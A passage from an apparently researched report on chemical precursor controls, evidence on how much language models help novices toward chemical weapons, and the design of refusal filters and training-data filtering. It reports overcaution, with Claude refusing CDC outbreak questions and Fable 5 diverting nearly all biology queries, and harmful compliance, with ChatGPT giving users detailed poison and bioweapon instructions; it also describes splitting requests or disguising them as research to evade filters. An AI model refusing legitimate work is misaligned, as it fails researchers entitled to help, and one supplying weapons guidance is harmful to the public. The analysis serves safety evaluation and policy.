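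The new entries soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, about two months after they took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the schedules.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, listing brought the Novichok agents under the treaty's declaration and verification rules. The OPCW also added reference data on some of them to the database its laboratories use to identify samples. The 27-month delay therefore affected the monitoring of an agent that the general purpose criterion already covered. A delay can matter more for drug precursors, because EU law attaches no binding duties to unlisted chemicals, though member states may adopt their own.

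### What an incomplete list can still do

Controlling A can still help even if D and E remain on sale, because it can make production more expensive and less reliable, at least for a while. In mid-1995 the US government cut off part of the supply of methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Related hospital admissions halved, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially, and the effects were largely temporary.

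The later American rules on cold medicines had a narrower effect. Because states introduced them at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states with and without them. It estimates that the rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36%. Fewer laboratories would mean fewer fires and less toxic waste, but users could still buy methamphetamine made elsewhere.

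Lists also help governments spot suspicious shipments. When a company plans to export a listed precursor, its government can notify the importing country through an INCB platform before the shipment leaves. Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment*, reports that governments monitored more than 34,000 planned shipments this way in 2025. That March, they stopped three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor, enough by INCB's estimate to make at least 700 million potentially lethal doses.

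That chemical was one of the two fentanyl precursors added to the UN tables in December 2024, about three months earlier. Governments can also send notices about unlisted chemicals, but only voluntarily and through a separate system. At the end of 2024, 42 governments were using the voluntary system, compared with 145 countries regularly using the one for listed chemicals. Without the listing, the shipment might still have been stopped, but far fewer governments would have been in a position to notice it.

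Warnings from companies are patchier. The European Commission counted 324 reports of suspicious transactions across the EU in 2023. Three countries received about two-thirds of them, and seven received none. In the same year, authorities made about 1,900 seizures of traditional precursors that had been diverted from lawful trade. Company reports may have led to some of those seizures, but they can't have led to most of them unless a single report often led to several.

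Prosecutors can build a case on a listed chemical itself, for instance by showing that the holder had no licence, but with an unlisted chemical they usually have to prove what the person meant to do with it. EU countries can give their authorities powers over suspicious dealings in unlisted precursors, but few have done so, and the Commission found that officials struggled to gather enough evidence to step in. EU trade rules let officials block an unlisted chemical at the border but not seize it. Police can do more where national law allows. Xinhua reports that Chinese police have seized 27.7 tonnes of unlisted precursors since 2025 and arrested 157 people in cases involving precursors and similar substances.

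Pushing producers towards designer precursors also helps the authorities. Banning an ordinary industrial chemical would hurt thousands of honest companies, but a chemical with no lawful trade has few innocent buyers. Once officials can recognise it, they have good reason to question anyone who ships a tonne of it.

This evidence comes from the drug trade and may not carry over to chemical weapons. Drug producers need tonnes of ingredients year after year, so even a temporary shortage costs them money. Someone planning a single attack needs much less, and only once. However, drug producers can pay chemists and find suppliers willing to make an unlisted ingredient to order. A person working alone can usually do neither, so a control on the best-known route might be enough to stop them, unless they can learn another.

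## How much does a model add to books and search engines?

Both a language model and a library could teach a person working alone another route to a chemical, so the model's contribution should be measured by how much further that person gets with it than with books and a search engine. For chemistry, the published evidence consists mainly of multiple-choice tests, the opinions of a handful of experts and one large trial in which people wrote plans but did not carry them out.

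### What a model can add, and what gets in the way

Suppose someone who last studied chemistry at school wants to make aspirin. The facts are scattered across a worksheet, an old patent, a supplier's catalogue and a few videos. A search engine will find each of them, but the person has to know what to search for and how the pieces fit together. A model can gather the facts into one answer and explain them at the person's level, including what "recrystallise" means. It can also adapt the worksheet to the glassware they have. If no crystals appear, the person can describe what is in the beaker and ask what went wrong.

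Search engines already find facts well, and good textbooks explain them. A model probably adds most by helping users adapt a procedure or diagnose a failure, which used to take a teacher or a colleague. Bengio and colleagues report that models let novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than with internet searches alone. Experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview told its developer, Anthropic, that the model compressed weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session.

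However, the answers are often wrong. Alampara and colleagues warn that models can invent chemical reactions and safety procedures, and that they are much less accurate on research published after their training data ends. When Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and yield figures that were guesses. The model also tended to offer optimistic plans and revise them only when a user objected.

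Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. Novices therefore have the most to gain from a model but are the least able to check it. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this impression might arise partly because people don't notice mistakes outside their own field.

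Even with a correct answer, the user still has to do the physical work. A model can suggest what a cloudy liquid might mean, but only if the user notices the cloudiness and mentions it.

### The 40,000 molecules of 2022

The best-known demonstration of AI and chemical weapons used a specialised program that proposes new molecules, not a language model. The drug-discovery researcher Fabio Urbina and colleagues published it in 2022. Drug designers normally set such a program to avoid molecules that look poisonous. Urbina's team reversed that preference, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a trivial change, and the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic. The team made none of these molecules, which according to Alampara and colleagues included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical warfare agents.

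The list included known agents, which suggests that the program's predictions had some basis, but nobody tested the other compounds. The program also proposed compounds rather than synthesis routes. Someone who wants to poison people has little need for new compounds, because the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules already list many. A new compound would mainly help a state or group that wanted to avoid the scheduled chemicals, and it would still be a chemical weapon under the convention's general purpose criterion.

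Alampara and colleagues point out that making such compounds takes expertise, controlled precursors and specialised equipment, which they consider far beyond most non-state groups. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot adds for a novice. But developers have since been adding chat interfaces to chemical design programs, so people without training can operate them. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier this makes the programs to use, and call the effect on overall risk unclear.

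### Tests of chemical knowledge

WMDP-Chemistry, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy question set, is a common test of hazardous chemical knowledge. It has 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing gives about 25%. Reflection used it to test its open model Beam and describes the test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Subject experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked them. The topics include synthesis, purification and procurement, but the writers left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish, so the test covers knowledge that is close to the dangerous material.

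Human experts scored 43.3%, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Models had already passed them in mid-2025, when Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.4% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9%. In Reflection's November 2026 report, a group of open models scored from 58.6% to 78.2%, with Beam at 62.4%.

The best open models of 2026 thus did no better than the leading models of 2025, although AI had improved greatly at most other tasks in between. Part of the reason may be that Reflection didn't let the models reason or write out an answer, but recorded which of the letters A to D each model gave the highest probability. The models may also have little room left to improve their scores, if some of the questions they still get wrong are ambiguous or have disputed answers. A few points' difference between two models is weak evidence that one would help a novice more than the other.

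The best models' lead of more than 30 points over the experts is also less alarming than it looks, because a chemist who knows one field well may never have needed to learn how people in another buy or purify their materials, while a model has learned from text about all of them.

Reflection rated Beam's effect on chemical weapons risk as "Limited", as it did for biological weapons. It reasoned that Beam's chemical knowledge was comparable to that of other open-weight models and did not go beyond general public science. Comparing Beam with other models sets a baseline that shifts as new models are released. If every developer compares its new model with those already available, small improvements can add up to a large one without any developer reporting an increase. Anthropic avoided this problem with Mythos Preview by measuring uplift against the tools people had in 2023.

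Researchers have built larger tests of chemical safety. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an online commentary on these tests, lists ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 prompts about the properties, legality and synthesis of chemicals, and SOSBench, which has 3,000 prompts across six scientific fields. Its main criticism is that all such tests cover what a model knows or refuses to answer, and none measures whether a model could help defenders, such as an analyst trying to spot a weapons programme in trade records and satellite images.

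### What developers found in 2026

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, risks and safeguards. The cards include tests that outsiders can't easily repeat, because the company can remove the model's trained refusals before testing. Companies also see what users ask for, which indicates the users' interest but not their ability.

In April 2026 Anthropic relied on two experts with long experience in defence against chemical weapons for its chemical assessment of Mythos Preview. They worked through scenarios with more than 3,000 casualties, worse than any known terrorist attack. Anthropic reported their conclusions in one sentence, which said their findings mirrored those of the biology testers. Those testers had found the model strong at combining published work, but prone to overcomplicated plans and too confident in its speculations.

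Anthropic gave more detail on chemistry for Mythos 5.1. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 3 meant help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 meant insights that only a few world-leading experts could offer. Two of the chemistry experts gave the model a 3, and a third gave it a 0.

One of these experts thought the model added nothing to books and search engines, and two thought it was like having a specialist on call. With so few ratings, an average would mostly hide this disagreement. The experts may have disagreed because they chose different scenarios, asked different questions or had different ideas of what a simple web search turns up. Because they were experts, their ratings are also only predictions of what a less knowledgeable person would gain.

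Anthropic nonetheless treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The company calls this a conservative choice and says it is difficult to be fully confident either way. It judged that the model could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. It had been less sure of this with the earlier Mythos 5, and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

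MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's conclusions on Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run more tests with people and to commission independent risk assessments. The chemistry results support that advice, because a third or fourth expert opinion could completely change the overall finding, and readers have to rely on the company's choice of experts and its summary of their views.

OpenAI puts biological and chemical risks in one category, but the four tests of practical laboratory knowledge reported in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra were all in biology. Astra scored 56% on virology troubleshooting questions, against an expert benchmark of 31%. It also scored higher than the experts at correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (48% to 36%), but lower on well-known published ones (41% to 54%).

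Astra's result on the fourth test, which covered tacit knowledge, depended heavily on how refusals were scored. Astra got 63% of the questions right, below the expert benchmark of 80%. Because it refused many of them, OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as correct, which was 90%. That figure is an upper limit on the model's ability, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong. With refusals counted as correct, Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI applied its stricter "High" safeguards to the whole category as a precaution.

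### Trials with people

A trial can measure uplift directly by giving some people a model and others only a search engine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind that covered chemistry. Researchers at Amazon ran it with the firm Nemesys Insights, using a model that had not yet been released.

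The chemical part had 137 participants. All had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but none had finished a degree in the field. Each wrote a plan for a chemical attack in a fictional scenario that specified the substance, the target and the budget. The researchers divided them into three groups:

| Group | People | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 47 | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part |
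| Model from the start | 45 | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |
| Search, then model | 45 | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised it with the model |

Chemists graded the technical side of each plan, and specialists in terrorism and security graded the operational side, such as the chance of avoiding arrest. None of the graders knew which plans had involved the model. The researchers compared the 45 plans written using the model from the start to the 92 written using search alone. They also compared each revised plan to its first version.

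The study counted a gain as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. Of the four fields studied, only the radiological one met this standard. In chemistry, the model produced no technical gain, although operational scores rose when people revised their plans.

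The operational gain is hard to interpret because the revising group had a second day to work as well as the model. Nobody revised a plan with a search engine alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time or a night's sleep. The finding of no technical gain also has limits. With about 45 people in a group, the study could have missed a modest effect, and its standard was strict because it required both kinds of gain. The graders also had to estimate whether the plans would work, since nobody carried them out.

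Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 69% of the chemical cases, yet participants with the model produced plans that were technically no better than those of the search-only participants. Perhaps the search-only participants found equally good information online, or those with the model did not make full use of what it told them. Experts' favorable ratings of a model's answers do not measure uplift, which is a reason for caution about the system cards.

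Evidence from biology, however, suggests by analogy that models can add substantially to what novices achieve with the internet alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with access to several 2025 models and some with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores for experts using the internet on four of the tests, and the novices with models outscored them on three.

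The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so people were not getting the best out of them. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in obtaining dual-use information despite the safeguards. However, only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without models.

The results of the two trials are compatible. Zhang and colleagues mostly gave people problems with a correct answer, which models are good at finding. Gupta and colleagues had experts grade long plans in which one good answer might make little difference. Being four times as accurate on biology questions does not make someone four times as likely to succeed in a laboratory, and it is even weaker evidence about chemistry.

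*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices did biology tasks in a physical laboratory. The researchers concluded that strong performance on knowledge tests may overstate how much models help with practical work. Novices may not recognise an incomplete answer or know what to ask next. The researchers also suggest that using a model well may take more practice than the four hours of training participants received before the study.

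Reflection ran a much smaller trial for the *Beam Model Technical Report*. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used a rival open model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. However, the trial had no group without a model, so it could not measure how much either one helped beyond a search engine. An average also understates the importance of the outlier. Serious attacks are rare, and if a model helps one person in ten a great deal and the rest not at all, that person accounts for nearly all the risk.

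### Why chemistry is hard to test

Much of this evidence comes from biology, which often stands in for chemistry. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both fields because biological threats could be more severe. Unlike a chemical, a disease can spread from person to person. A company with limited time has good reason to start with biology, but the results may not apply to chemistry.

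The Amazon trial gives direct evidence that findings from biology may not apply to chemistry. Gupta and colleagues found that experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in only 19% of biological cases, far below the share for chemistry. They concluded that researchers must test each field separately. A developer that tested only biology could miss an increase in chemical ability. It could also overestimate the chemical danger, because materials may be a bigger obstacle when a chemist has to make every gram than when microbes multiply.

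*Mind the Chemical Gap* makes a similar criticism and cites a March 2026 report from an OPCW advisory group on AI. This support looks weaker than the piece implies, because it quotes what it calls independent commentary on the report but lists a source dated November 2025, four months before the report came out. The system cards are better evidence, since they show directly how few chemistry experts took part.

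The law also makes this question hard to study. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish the results, could unintentionally break national security laws or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most informative trial would have novices try to make a real chemical agent with and without a model. No responsible researcher would run it, and it would probably be illegal in most countries. The Convention permits work for protection against chemical weapons, so a government laboratory could lawfully study some of these questions, but it might well classify the results.

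Researchers therefore use harmless proxy tasks, such as making a medicine. A trial using aspirin, for example, could measure whether novices with a model get a purer product, recover from mistakes more often or finish sooner. Those results would be useful, but they would not show whether the novices could obtain a restricted ingredient, avoid a seller's suspicion or handle something deadly without hurting themselves. The trial would also not test the model's safeguards, because developers don't train models to refuse questions about aspirin.

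Secrecy also affects the scoring. Nemesys Insights also designed the marking scheme for Reflection's virus trial, and deliberately left out several important steps so that the scheme could not serve as a guide. This was sensible, but a high score would not have shown that a plan was complete. Outsiders often have to check a developer's conclusions without the questions, the answers or the marking scheme.

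### What better planning does to the odds

People disagree about how much uplift matters partly because they have different steps in mind. To see how the steps combine, suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who sets out to make a harmful chemical has a 0.2 chance of producing a workable plan. If they do, they have a 0.1 chance of obtaining the materials and equipment, and if they manage that too, a 0.1 chance of carrying out the plan. Their overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.002.

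| Invented case | Planning | Materials | Execution | Overall chance | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and search engines | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 2 |
| A model improves planning | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 8 |
| The same, with access to materials halved | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 4 |

Sceptics are right that the physical steps still stop almost everyone. Even a perfect plan would raise the overall chance of success to only 0.01, so 990 of 1,000 attempts would fail. A demonstration that a model can write an excellent plan provides no evidence about the physical steps.

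Those who worry about models are right that the risk has still quadrupled, from two successful attacks to eight, which is much worse however many attempts fail. The table also keeps the number of attempts at 1,000, but more people might try if planning were easier.

Halving access to materials halves the overall chance, however good the plan is. Chemical controls therefore remain useful even if models make planning easy. In this example, though, halving access still leaves the chance at double what it was before the model. To bring it back to 0.002, governments would have to cut access to a quarter of its original level.

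The calculation also bears on whether models mainly help novices or people who already have expertise, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an open debate. Suppose a trained chemist starts with a 0.8 chance of planning well, a 0.5 chance of carrying out the plan, and the same 0.1 chance of getting the materials. The overall chance of success is 0.04. If a model raises the planning chance to 0.9, the overall chance rises to 0.045. This adds five successes per 1,000 attempts, almost as many as the six the novice gained when planning went from 0.2 to 0.8. A small improvement for a skilled person can therefore matter as much as a large one for a beginner, although there are far fewer skilled people.

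No published study gives real values for these odds. The Amazon trial suggests that the model it tested did not improve novices' technical planning in chemistry by close to a factor of four. The biology results leave open the possibility that other models or more patient users would do better.

A model can affect more than planning. Good advice on a failed experiment could raise the odds of successful execution, as could paying a remote laboratory to do the work. A confident mistake by the model could lower them by ruining the only batch of ingredients. A model can also change the odds of obtaining materials. If a government controls ingredient A, and someone learns from a model about a route that uses D and E instead, the model has improved that person's access to materials without supplying any.

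## Why can a model not simply refuse restricted subjects?

If a model can tell someone how to get round a control on an ingredient, the obvious remedy is to make it refuse. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also filter questions and answers, but it is hard to write a rule for what to refuse. A customs officer can open a container and a police officer can visit a garage, but a chatbot's safeguards mostly have to rely on what the user has typed. A rule can be based on the substance in the request, what the user wants to do with it, or who the user is and why they want to know.

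### Three ways to decide

Refusing by substance is closest to how chemical law works. A developer could load the treaty schedules and drug tables into a filter and block every question about a listed substance. The filter would block a request for a route to a nerve agent, but it would also block a nurse asking how to treat nerve agent poisoning and a patient asking about the side effects of a controlled painkiller. It would not block questions about an unlisted ingredient, even if that ingredient led to the same banned substance as a listed one.

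Filtering by action avoids some of these mistakes. The filter could allow questions about what a substance is, how to store it or what to do after a spill, and block questions about making or buying it. But making and buying compounds is much of a synthetic chemist's job. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) reviews models that predict the products of reactions, plan routes and turn published procedures into instructions for laboratory robots. In one project it describes, a model called Chemma helped chemists find suitable conditions for a previously unreported reaction within 15 experiments. A filter based on action alone would block this work, along with the school aspirin lesson.

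Judging requests by their purpose would match the general purpose criterion, under which the same chemicals are lawful if used to make dye but count as a weapon if meant for poisoning. But a model usually has only the user's word for the purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

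A company can check who its users are instead of trusting what they say. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, wants companies to restrict a broader range of biological information to approved users. Other specialists in the same article thought chatbots could be especially dangerous in the hands of trained scientists. Trained scientists are also the people most likely to pass a credential check, while a curious sixth-former or a small firm without a university address might fail it.

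All three methods have trouble with a series of questions that are each ordinary on their own. In the aspirin lesson, a pupil might ask how to keep a reagent dry, then how to filter crystals, then how to test for a leftover ingredient. Each question applies to many preparations and none mentions aspirin, but together the answers cover much of the worksheet. It helps if the developer has its filter read the whole conversation, but a student revising for a practical exam asks much the same questions in much the same order, and there is no obvious point at which a series of answers becomes a recipe.

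### Checking the substance and the action together

Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models in *ChemGuard-MS*, then built a filter that checks the substance and the requested action together. For the audit, they chose 100 compounds that official and scientific records mark as risky and 200 reference compounds that had shown no activity in any toxicity test run on them. They asked each model, in separate conversations, questions such as what a compound was and how to make, prepare or obtain it. People then labelled the answers.

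The models were somewhat more cautious about risky compounds, giving substantive help with 74.8% of requests about them, compared with 90.5% of requests about reference compounds. These figures include partial as well as complete help, so they do not mean that three-quarters of the answers about risky compounds would have worked in a laboratory.

Shao and colleagues also checked whether models were less likely to help with a compound they had recognised as controlled. When a model had mentioned the compound's regulatory status in the identification conversation, it gave substantive help in the other conversation 73.2% of the time (1,045 of 1,428 cases). When it had not, it helped 77.8% of the time (601 of 772). The difference of 4.7 percentage points is within statistical error, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 points less help to 8 points more. A developer therefore can't assume that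 a model which correctly describes a compound as controlled will withhold help when asked how to make it.

Models were also poor at recognising precursors. The researchers asked eight models about four chemicals that the law lists as drug precursors. When the question was what the chemical was, 4 of 64 answers mentioned its precursor status. When the question was whether it was a precursor, 44 of 64 answers were yes, but only 7 of those cited an applicable legal framework. Some gave the chemical's toxicity or corrosiveness as the reason, but neither property makes a chemical a listed precursor. The researchers picked the four chemicals by hand, and four is a very small sample. Still, a safeguard meant to follow the drug tables would work better if it looked chemicals up in the tables instead of relying on what a model learned in training.

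Checking a chemical against a list of controlled substances fails when the chemical is new, so Shao and colleagues tested whether a screening program could spot dangerous compounds before regulators listed them. For each of 132 past additions to US controls, they rebuilt the list from just before the addition. The program then compared the new compound's structure and physical properties with those of compounds already on the list. They set the program's threshold so that it would wrongly flag roughly 5% of ordinary background compounds. In 25 cases the earlier list was too short for a comparison, which left 107 cases to test.

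The program caught 57 of the 58 compounds whose core structure already appeared on the list, but only 33 of the 49 with a new core. Adding predictions of how each compound would act on 12 targets in the human body, such as receptors in the brain, lowered the total caught from 90 to 89. A control list that defines families of related compounds is also weaker against compounds with a new core.

The full system, ChemGuard-MS, combines this screening with official lists and a small language model that sorts requests into four kinds: descriptions, protective advice, help making or altering a compound, and help obtaining one. The system allows descriptions and protective advice for every compound. It blocks requests to make or obtain a compound that the lists or the screening program have flagged. If the evidence about the compound is incomplete, it holds the request for review. Otherwise, it allows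 the request. The system is meant to sit between a model and laboratory tools, where a block or a hold stops the tool from running. A laboratory could apply such a check to instructions from any model, including an open-weight one.

They tested it with 82 compounds that the United States had placed under control after 2016 and 410 reference compounds, pairing each with 64 set requests:

| What the request asked for | Requests | Allowed | Held for review | Blocked |
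|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making or obtaining a controlled compound | 2,624 | 0 | 160 | 2,464 |
| Making or obtaining a reference compound | 13,120 | 9,824 | 2,752 | 544 |
| A description of any compound | 7,872 | 7,603 | 224 | 45 |
| Protective advice about any compound | 7,872 | 7,872 | 0 | 0 |

No request to make or obtain a controlled compound got through, and the system allowed 98.3% of requests for descriptions and protective advice. The burden fell mainly on harmless laboratory work, where the system blocked or held 25.1% of requests to make or obtain reference compounds. Most of these were holds to check a compound's identity or source, so better records could reduce them without loosening the filter.

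The wrongly restricted descriptions all came from two of the set requests. One was to explain the fields on a form for acquiring samples, and the other was to edit a chemical summary. Both contained words about making or buying chemicals, although the user wanted help with paperwork.

These results probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers had seen the wording of the test requests during development, and they used simulated tools instead of a working laboratory. Official lists also helped flag 59 of the 82 controlled compounds, but they would not help with a chemical that regulators have yet to notice. In another test, using only the molecular records available before each compound was listed, the system directly blocked 83.2% of requests to make or obtain the new compounds and held the rest. But it also blocked or held every such request for a reference compound, which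 would have halted work in an ordinary laboratory.

Medicines and new psychoactive substances made up 88.5% of the 3,344 compounds in the collection used for ChemGuard-MS. Precursors and industrial poisons were much less common, so the study offers little guidance on chemical weapons. ChemGuard-MS also doesn't distinguish between users, so it would block a licensed manufacturer of a controlled painkiller just as it would anyone else, unless somebody added a way to recognise the licence.

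### A hundred malicious questions in ten million

When malicious questions are rare, nearly all the questions an accurate filter flags can be innocent. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10 million chemistry questions, 100 of them malicious, and its filter catches 95% of malicious questions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The filter would flag 95 malicious questions and 99,999 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,054 would be correct.

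| Invented filter | Malicious questions flagged | Innocent questions flagged | Flags for each real catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, with 1% false alarms | 95 | 99,999 | about 1,054 |
| Catches 99%, with 1% false alarms | 99 | 99,999 | about 1,011 |
| Catches 95%, with 0.1% false alarms | 95 | about 10,000 | about 106 |

Cutting false alarms changes the last column a great deal, while catching more of the malicious questions barely changes it because there are so few. False alarms are hard to cut in practice because they don't fall evenly on all users. Someone asking about aspirin will rarely set off the filter, while a toxicologist or a poisons-unit doctor may set it off every day.

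The number of false flags also limits what a company can sensibly do with them. A person who spent two minutes on each question flagged by the first filter would need more than 3,300 hours to read them all. Reporting every flagged user to the police would mean reporting almost 100,000 innocent users along with the 95 real cases. A company could run a second, more careful filter on the flagged questions. If the second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 90 malicious questions and 1,000 innocent ones. However, both filters are likely to flag an innocent question about the lethal dose of a drug, so the real improvement would be smaller.

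Refusing a flagged question takes less effort than investigating it, and does less harm when the flag is wrong. Handing the question to a weaker model does even less harm. But these mild responses leave a malicious user free to try again.

### Missed requests at OpenAI, false alarms at Anthropic

The Wall Street Journal published an investigation into hazardous requests to ChatGPT on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). It reported that hundreds of users worldwide had asked about biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer, and that some had received detailed answers. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the investigation for Gizmodo. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. Experts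 in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that some users got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought even high-school biology students could follow. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of the investigation, describes a user who asked how to make a highly toxic substance, received thorough instructions, and only then expressed a wish to kill their parents. A filter based on the user's purpose would have had nothing to act on until after the chatbot had answered.

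OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and American law did not require it to. The company told the Journal it refers requests to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible. It also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

Accounts of the investigation suggest that refusal failed in these cases, but that monitoring worked well enough to find the users later. The "hundreds" of users include only those who were discovered. They are also a tiny share of ChatGPT's total audience, so OpenAI faces a base rate at least as difficult as the one in the invented example. Some of the most serious claims come from unnamed people, and neither Pearl nor The Decoder reports that anyone acted on an answer. Gizmodo judged that reliable books are probably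 still more dangerous than AI models, but expected that to change as the technology improves.

The Decoder also reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, because this would hinder health researchers. This seems to be more than a commercial excuse, since mistaken refusals can do harm. Earlier in 2026, according to Digi.no, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was tracing a virus outbreak on a cruise ship when Claude refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen".

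Anthropic had deliberately accepted this kind of error when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At launch, it blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic said it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but that misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

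In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train its filter, with comments from outside experts, and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version sent 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. This figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the filter misses. Anthropic says only that it checked that the filter still generally catches harmful content and dual-use research.

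False alarms also have a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. A company that filters strictly can lose customers to one that doesn't, and malicious users can switch too.

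Even after the update, Fable 5 passes questions about toxicology, virology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development, and plans to give researchers access through a verification scheme. The block on toxicology also affects chemistry, because drug companies and factory inspectors need to know how a compound harms the body.

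### Taking the knowledge out of the training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning a restricted subject by removing hazardous documents from its training data, which leaves the model much less to refuse. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, because every downloaded copy has the same gap in its knowledge, whereas a filter that runs on the developer's servers doesn't cover those copies.

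In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested filtering material about CBRN weapons out of pretraining data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. On multiple-choice questions from the WMDP set, filtering cut accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the models' advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. General knowledge, prose and coding did not get significantly worse. The result is encouraging but modest, because the unfiltered model was not far above guessing.

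Chen and colleagues had trouble defining what to remove. Their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents used a large model with written instructions. When they used it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real documents differ from artificial ones, and that harm is too subtle to specify in simple instructions. They also found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

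*Deep Ignorance*, whose two-stage filter for biological threats appeared earlier, gives stronger evidence that removal can last. Its filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and the study found no loss in unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, because a model can summarise and explain a document on a subject it has never read about.

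Kyle O'Brien, who led that work, has since expressed worry in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. O'Brien argues there that aggressive filtering may work for a while but will not hold up as models become more capable.

More precise filtering could reduce the damage to useful knowledge. A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard an entire textbook chapter on solvents, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve knowledge of neighbouring biology.

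When both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge, removing tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than removing documents. Token filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. The largest one predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models did little better than guess on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The researchers could still train the models to decline medical questions, despite the concern that a model might need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it.

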